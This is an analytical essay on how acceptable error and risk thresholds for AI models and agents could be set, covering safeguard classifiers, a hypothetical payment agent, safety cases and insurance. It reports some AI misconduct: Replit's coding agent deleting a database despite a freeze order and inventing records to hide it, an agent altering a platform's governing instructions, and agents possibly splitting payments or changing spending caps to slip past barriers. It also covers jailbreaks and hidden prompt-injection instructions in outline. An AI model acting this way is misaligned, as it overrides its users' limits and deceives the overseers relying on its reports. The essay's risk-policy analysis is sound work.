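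Anthropic mostly describes the remaining risk in words. In July, it rated the risk that Claude Opus 5 would act against its developers' intentions as "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to "low" in September, after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Readers can tell from the change that Anthropic is more worried, but not how much more.

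Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the overall risk into separate claims, including that severe, hidden misalignment in all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1% and 60% gets a risk of 0.4%, while one who takes them to mean 0.1% and 80% gets 0.02%, which is 20 times lower. Stated probabilities would be rough estimates, but the two readers would know that they disagreed.

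### Filters and their errors

Anthropic releases its most capable models in two versions. Claude Mythos is for approved organisations, and Claude Fable is the same model with classifiers, which are filters that block risky requests about biology and cybersecurity. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests.

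This figure combines harmless and dangerous requests and leaves out the dangerous ones that got through, so it is neither a false alarm rate nor a miss rate. Suppose the filters interrupt 5% of a million sessions, and one session in 100,000 is a serious attempt at misuse. At most ten of the 50,000 interruptions are then justified. The filters are still worthwhile if they catch all ten and a successful attempt would do more than 5,000 times as much harm as an interruption. That seems plausible for biological weapons, especially since an interruption only means that Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead.

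In September, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a "wider safety margin" because the model was better at cyberattacks, and accepted that the filters would keep blocking some harmless requests. It had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that would allow the most serious misuse. In November, it released Fable 5.2 to all users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the safeguards with making this possible.

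Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) report the pause, but the CyberScoop article confuses it with a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes that decision.

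In the explanation that CyberScoop quotes, Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The statement gives no target error rate. It is also unclear whether the classifiers were missing too many dangerous requests or could catch enough of them only by blocking too many harmless ones.

The pause shows that Anthropic is willing to lose sales over an acceptance threshold for its safeguards. But without a published figure, outsiders can't check whether the classifiers have met the threshold when releases resume, or whether the threshold has changed. Anthropic may have good reason to keep the figure from attackers, but it could share the figure with the outside evaluators who now work inside the company according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

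An error rate for a filter is also harder to interpret than one for a medical test, because people try to defeat the filter. If it stops 99% of dangerous requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Once someone finds a wording that works, others can copy it, and the filter may then miss nearly every request that uses it. Anthropic therefore also aims for its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for finding weaknesses.

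Agents that browse the web face a similar threat. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email, and a tester can measure how often an agent obeys them. Suppose an agent obeys 1% of hidden instructions and encounters 1,000 a day. It will obey about ten a day. If it can send money or read private messages, each of those ten could do real damage. As with the jailbreaks, attackers will concentrate on whatever works, so the rate in use could soon exceed the rate in the test.

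A measured error rate becomes an acceptance threshold only if the developer decides beforehand what result would stop the release. Anthropic's scaling policy doesn't set a limit for hidden instructions because it covers only catastrophic risks. OpenAI reported a 0% rate in testing for GPT-6 Astra exceeding its user's authorisation, but that result alone doesn't show whether 2% would have been too high for release.

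### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets no error limits for high-risk systems, and the technical standards that might supply them are still in preparation. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind Claude and ChatGPT. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with these rules. Developers who follow the code must set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, normally as levels of capability. In April 2025, Fortune reported that some members of the European Parliament objected to a draft of the code that made testing for disinformation voluntary.

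According to The Next Web (August 2026), the European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to restrict the sale of general-purpose models and to evaluate them itself instead of relying on developers' results.

GovAI describes developers' own frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. This gave legislators rules that companies had already shown they could follow, but the laws also inherited the frameworks' lack of acceptance thresholds. Anthropic notes that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with specific thresholds, but these describe how much harm counts as a catastrophe and don't set an acceptable probability for one.

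In the US, the federal government tests some models before release, but its standard is not public. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw them (also mentioned in Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

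In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information. A developer may therefore have to satisfy the government without a public account of which tests it must pass or how well it must do. Outsiders also can't tell whether the government held other companies to the standard it used in its June decision.

### Should the law contain a number?

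The strongest reason to leave numeric error limits out of the AI Act is the range of systems it covers. A limit that suits exam-marking software would be far too loose for a medical device, and the right balance between false alarms and misses differs even among medical devices. The FDA likewise sets no minimum accuracy for eye-screening software.

Laws also change slowly compared with AI. Anthropic abandoned its sixfold buffer after 13 months, and changing a law usually takes longer than changing a company policy. A bad threshold can be worse than none if it makes people think they are protected, as with Virginia's 98% rule for face recognition, which set no limit on false matches. Legislators could set a limit of one in a million for the rarest disasters, but no test before release could show that a model had met it.

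A developer that chooses its own standard has a financial interest in choosing one it can meet. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge whether each developer's argument is adequate. According to Ortutay, Amodei wants the law to require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Independent judges would reduce the conflict of interest, but they would still have to decide what counts as adequate.

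AI systems vary too much for legislators to set one error rate for all of them, but a regulator could set one for a particular kind of filter or medical test and revise it every year. That would give developers a target to plan for and let the public see whether a product had missed it.

Liability law can penalise carelessness without setting an error threshold in advance. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. A court can consider details that no legislator foresaw, but only after someone has been hurt, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Amodei and Mowshowitz both conclude that liability is necessary but can't ensure safety by itself.

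## Justifying a threshold for a frontier agent

The law and developers' frameworks mostly give no figure for how reliable an AI agent has to be, so a company that wants to use one has to choose a figure and defend it. Fischhoff and colleagues (1981) argue in *Acceptable Risk* that people accept a risk only as part of an option, which also has benefits and which they choose over the available alternatives.

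Suppose a hospital has an agent that interprets between doctors and patients and makes a serious mistake in 2% of conversations. During the day, the hospital has human interpreters who make such mistakes in 1%, so the agent is hard to justify. At three in the morning, no interpreter is available, and without the agent the doctors would rely on gestures or on the patient's child. The agent is then probably the best option, even with the same error rate.

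One error rate therefore can't fit all the uses of an agent. Even for a single use, an acceptable rate can stop being acceptable. If another company starts selling an agent that makes half as many mistakes at the same price, the hospital has no good reason to keep the old one.

This argument is easy to abuse, because a developer keen to release a model can always decide that the benefits outweigh the risks. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, want companies to set limits in advance partly to prevent such motivated reasoning. They think whoever sets a limit should weigh the benefits at that point, even if nobody may later use those benefits to excuse a system that exceeds it.

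### What is different about agents

Like automated cars that run the same software, copies of an agent share faults. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that over 80% of business use depends on three model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), so a fault in one model could affect thousands of companies at once. They add that most application developers keep a second provider's model as a backup. This helps much less with wrong answers than with outages.

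As with jailbreaks, people deliberately look for an agent's errors, and they can now use other agents to find them. Trout and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that exploited a flaw in an AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the platform's database, including the instructions that governed the AI.

An agent's task can change after approval, because staff who trust it with small refunds may soon let it handle large ones. The model can change too. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many people found the model sycophantic.

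An agent can harm people who never chose to use it. Trout and colleagues mention Replit's coding agent, which deleted a working database after its user had told it to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover this up. The user had chosen to rely on the agent, but people whose details are in such a database have no say in that choice.

### Parity and expected cost

A hypothetical example helps compare the ways of justifying a threshold. A wholesaler wants an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent would handle a million payments a year and save $2 on each, or $2 million a year. Its small mistakes are cheap to correct, but a severe one would send $5 million to the wrong account, with no way to recover it.

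The wholesaler could require the agent to do no worse than the clerks it replaces. This is a reasonable standard for routine errors, because the company already tolerates the clerks' mistakes and can measure the common ones from its own records. But a single company rarely has enough severe errors on record to apply the standard to them. If the clerks have lost $5 million once in 20 years, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about one such loss every four years to one every 800 years. Agents also make some mistakes that clerks hardly ever make, such as inventing thousands of records.

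Expected cost is closer to what Fischhoff and colleagues have in mind, because it includes the benefits. The agent pays for itself as long as severe losses cost less than the $2 million it saves. That allows 0.4 severe losses a year, or one in 2.5 million payments. If a better agent or a cheaper clerk becomes available, the wholesaler can redo the calculation.

But if the agent leaks suppliers' bank details, the suppliers bear most of the loss, which a calculation based on the wholesaler's own accounts may leave out.

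### A risk budget with barriers

The owner decides that the company can tolerate one severe loss in ten years. At a million payments a year, that is one severe loss per ten million payments, four times stricter than the break-even rate. A limit set in years still holds when the business grows. If the number of payments doubles, the limit per payment halves.

By the rule of three, showing through testing alone that the agent meets the budget would take about 30 million payments without a severe error, or 30 years of the company's business. But the agent doesn't have to meet the budget by itself, because the wholesaler can cap the agent's daily spending and hold each payment for 48 hours so that staff can cancel it. If these barriers stop all but one in 1,000 severe errors, the agent may make one severe error in every 10,000 payments. Testing the agent against that limit takes about 30,000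 payments without a severe error, or 11 days' work.

The wholesaler also needs to test the barriers. To show that no more than one in 1,000 severe errors gets through, it could feed in 3,000 faulty payments and check that the barriers stop every one. If each test gives 95% confidence, the two together give at least 90%.

All this assumes that the barriers fail independently of the agent, meaning that the agent's severe errors are no more likely to get past the barriers than the faulty payments in the test. This could be wrong in several ways. The agent might split a large payment into parts that each look normal, or change the cap if it has access to the settings. A forged invoice that fools the agent may also fool the person who reviews the payment.

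| Severe errors that get past the barriers | Highest severe error rate for the agent | Clean test payments needed |
|---|---|---|
| All (no barriers) | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000, plus 1% of a kind the barriers can't stop | 1 in 110,000 | 330,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in a million | 3 million |

In the third row, only one severe error in a hundred is of a kind the barriers always miss, but the agent has to be 11 times as reliable to compensate. If the wholesaler doesn't know about the weakness and approves the agent at one in 10,000, it should expect about one severe loss a year instead of one every ten years. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence about a system without considering dependence and common causes of failure. The best remedy is a barrier that the agent can't influence, such as a cap that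 the bank enforces.

Barriers also make the agent's errors easier to count. An agent that only just meets its limit makes about 100 severe errors a year, nearly all of which the barriers stop. If staff log 200, they learn that the agent is worse than they thought, long before they could tell from actual losses.

The budget is still a value judgement, and an average doesn't show whether losses happen together. If a shared fault caused ten severe losses in one week every 100 years, the agent would meet the budget, but the wholesaler would probably not survive. The wholesaler therefore also needs a limit on how much all the copies can lose in total before someone has to step in.

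### As low as reasonably practicable

ALARP is the British rule that a company must keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Suppose the wholesaler could halve the remaining risk by having a clerk approve every payment to a new account, at a cost of $50,000 a year. One severe loss in ten years costs an average of $500,000 a year, so the clerk would save $250,000 a year. ALARP would require the wholesaler to pay for the clerk even though the agent already meets its budget. The rule suits agents well because safeguards for them are improving quickly and many cost little.

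ALARP works best where an industry has settled on good practice, and agents are too new to have much of it. Trout and colleagues describe one candidate, the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: to read material from untrusted sources, to see private data, and to communicate externally or make important changes. The wholesaler's agent has all three, because it reads suppliers' invoices, sees the company's accounts and sends money. To follow the rule, the wholesaler could have one agent copy the amount and account number from each invoice into a form, and another make the payment without seeing the invoice.

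ALARP's vagueness, which critics blame for excessive caution, could lead to too little caution with agents. A developer can claim that a safeguard isn't practicable when there is no established practice to compare it with.

### Risk thresholds for frontier models

The wholesaler risks mainly its own money. A frontier model could also help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, which would harm people with no connection to the developer or its customers. For such cases, Koessler and colleagues propose risk thresholds, which set a maximum acceptable probability for a given amount of harm.

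"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds. It recommends basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because tests of a model's abilities are much more reliable than estimates of the harm it will cause.

This example uses invented numbers to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. Ten groups a year try to carry out a certain attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success, so the annual risk is about 1%. The risk threshold allows a model to add half a percentage point. A model that raises each group's chance to 0.15% reaches that limit, so the capability threshold is a 1.5-fold improvement in the groups' chances. But if the model also leads ten more groups to try, each with the same 0.15% chance, the annual risk rises to about 3%, which is four times the allowed increase. Anthropic's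 cut-offs for its bioweapons trial would be easier to judge if it had published a calculation like this.

Other industries don't offer a ready-made figure for the risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues find that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, these limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Some regulators lower the limit faster than the number of deaths rises. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit is one in 100,000 a year for an accident with ten deaths, one in 10 million for 100 deaths, and one in a billion for 1,000.

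The limit also depends on which risks it covers. US rules for rocket launches used to have separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each 30 in a million. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. Without a limit on the total, a developer could divide its risks into more categories and stay within the limit for each.

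Another difficulty is deciding what to compare a model with. Koessler and colleagues prefer to measure the risk a model adds, but the same model could add a lot of risk compared with a world without AI and almost none compared with a world that already has competitors' models. The second comparison would let every developer use the others' models to excuse the risk from its own.

Developers have made little use of risk thresholds since 2024. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they still rely on capability thresholds, often leave out safety margins, and lack a developed way to judge whether a model's combined risks are acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's framework 10% on stating its risk tolerance partly in numbers and 0% on stating it fully in numbers.

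Researchers are working on the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step method and applies it to cyberattacks. It points out that a capability may be harmless alone but dangerous when combined with another, and that numbers make it easier to see where people disagree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that the established methods of other safety-critical industries are of limited use for frontier AI. For now, a risk threshold seems more useful for showing a developer's assumptions than for deciding whether to release an agent.

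### Safety cases

A safety case can combine test results with evidence about barriers, monitoring and the people in charge, without reducing everything to one number. This is its main appeal for frontier models, because nobody can measure their worst failures directly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the usual method of multiplying probability by severity fails if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, because the severity seems infinite.

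Without a number, however, it is hard to say when the argument is good enough. In 2025, Anthropic concluded in a pilot risk report that the risk of Claude Opus 4 acting harmfully on its own was "very low, but not completely negligible". In 2026, it rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the label stayed the same even though the risk had risen. Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said that this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

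Outside reviewers can test such arguments. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is reasonable to use, but it is not available before a release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported another "very low" rating, for the risk from automated research.

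A safety case is also useful only to the extent that its readers understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that AI can now write safety cases that look coherent but that no person understands, and that decision-makers have less and less time to check them. They propose that whoever approves a system should have to explain the safety case's argument, predict what the system will do, and list what they don't understand. They devised tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.

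Barrett and colleagues considered a fictional robotics company that wants a coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. The company would need to base its safety case on one for the underlying model, but they found that frontier developers don't currently supply such safety cases. The wholesaler would have the same problem. It can test its caps and count its agent's errors, but it can't learn much about the faults its agent shares with every other copy of the model.

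Even without a single number, a safety case should include the numbers that exist. The wholesaler's could include the 30,000 clean payments, the 3,000 faulty ones and the reasons for thinking the barriers are independent. It should also list the changes that would make the evidence outdated, such as a new model or a higher spending cap.

### Limits set by insurers and courts

An insurer must price an agent's errors, and loses money if the price is too low. Trout and colleagues propose a formula that multiplies the severity of a loss by its probability and by how much the customer uses the agent. The insurer then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the risk of many customers claiming at once, and adds a profit margin.

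For the wholesaler, the first part is $5 million × 1 in 10 million × 1 million payments, or $500,000 a year. If the insurer adds half for shared faults and wants a 20% margin, the premium is $750,000 / 0.8, or about $940,000. If the evidence supports an error rate of only one in a million, the premium is $9.4 million, far more than the agent saves. The premium equals the saving at an error rate of about one in 4.7 million, which in effect becomes the acceptance threshold. Better evidence or better barriers would immediately save the wholesaler money.

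Past insurance claims are a poor guide to a technology that changes every few months, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely on tests. Ordinary tests would show how often an agent fails, and deliberate attacks would show how bad a failure can get. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly tries to price the risk from an agent's observed behaviour. There is some precedent for pricing risk without much data. Insurers of nuclear plants estimated the risk of incidents quite accurately in the 1970s, and have offered discounts of up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports.

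Shared faults are a bigger obstacle than missing data. An insurer can predict total fire claims from 1,000 customers fairly well if their fires are independent, but a fault in one AI model could lead all 1,000 to claim in the same week. Insurers protect themselves by adding exclusions and limiting policies to tens of millions of dollars. How many losses a fault has caused also becomes contentious. If one fault causes 100 wrong payments of $50,000 and the policy pays at most $1 million per event, the customer gets $5 million if a court counts 100 events and $1 million if it counts one.

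The market is still small. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In November, the insurer Cowbell launched a separate policy for smaller businesses that use agents. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the policy as covering cases that standard policies leave out.

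Insurance depends partly on liability law, because a company has less reason to insure against harm to others if it never has to pay for it. Neither is enough for the largest harms. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could strain to cover a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, and that governments would have to cover most of anything larger.

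Insurance can also make companies more careless, since someone else pays for their mistakes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Some insurers have instead underpriced risks to win customers, or helped clients hide damaging information. Trout proposes requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they own jointly. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the idea, but joint owners would have a reason to inspect each other's safeguards, because they would pay for each other's disasters.

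### Who should decide

The developer knows most about the model, can run tests that nobody else can, and can fix the problems it finds. But it has a financial interest in choosing a limit it already meets, and it lacks some of the relevant information. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what a model can do and how people use it, but governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse it and how vulnerable society is.

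The company that deploys an agent knows the task, the alternatives and the barriers. The wholesaler is much better placed than Anthropic or a government to decide how many misfiled invoices it can tolerate. It has a weaker claim to decide how often its agent may leak suppliers' bank details. It also depends on the developer for information about the model.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set limits on risks to public safety, because those risks fall on people outside the company and regulators have better incentives than companies. A regulator can also apply the same limit to competitors, so no developer loses business by being careful. Enforcing a limit is much harder than setting one, because a developer that has to stay below a risk threshold has a reason to produce low estimates. The regulator may need enough expertise to make its own estimates.

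The public has the strongest claim to set the threshold where people can't avoid the risk. How many deaths to tolerate in return for faster medical research is a question of values, and knowing how an AI model works doesn't make someone better at answering it. But most people don't have time to study risk models, and a majority can vote for benefits that put a minority in danger. Public inquiries, like those into Britain's nuclear power stations, take longer than the few months between new AI models.

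These claims mostly concern different errors, so they conflict less than they seem to. A deployer can reasonably set its own limits for mistakes that it can undo and whose consequences it bears. Where an agent can seriously harm outsiders, elected representatives should decide how much risk is tolerable, and a regulator should turn that decision into limits and check compliance. Developers would then have to supply the evidence, including the safety cases that their customers can't get today. The hardest cases are when deployers' ordinary errors add up to public harm. One wholesaler's wrong payments are its own business, but if thousands of companies use the same model and it fails for all of them on the same day, suppliers across the country go unpaid even though no company has exceeded its own limit.
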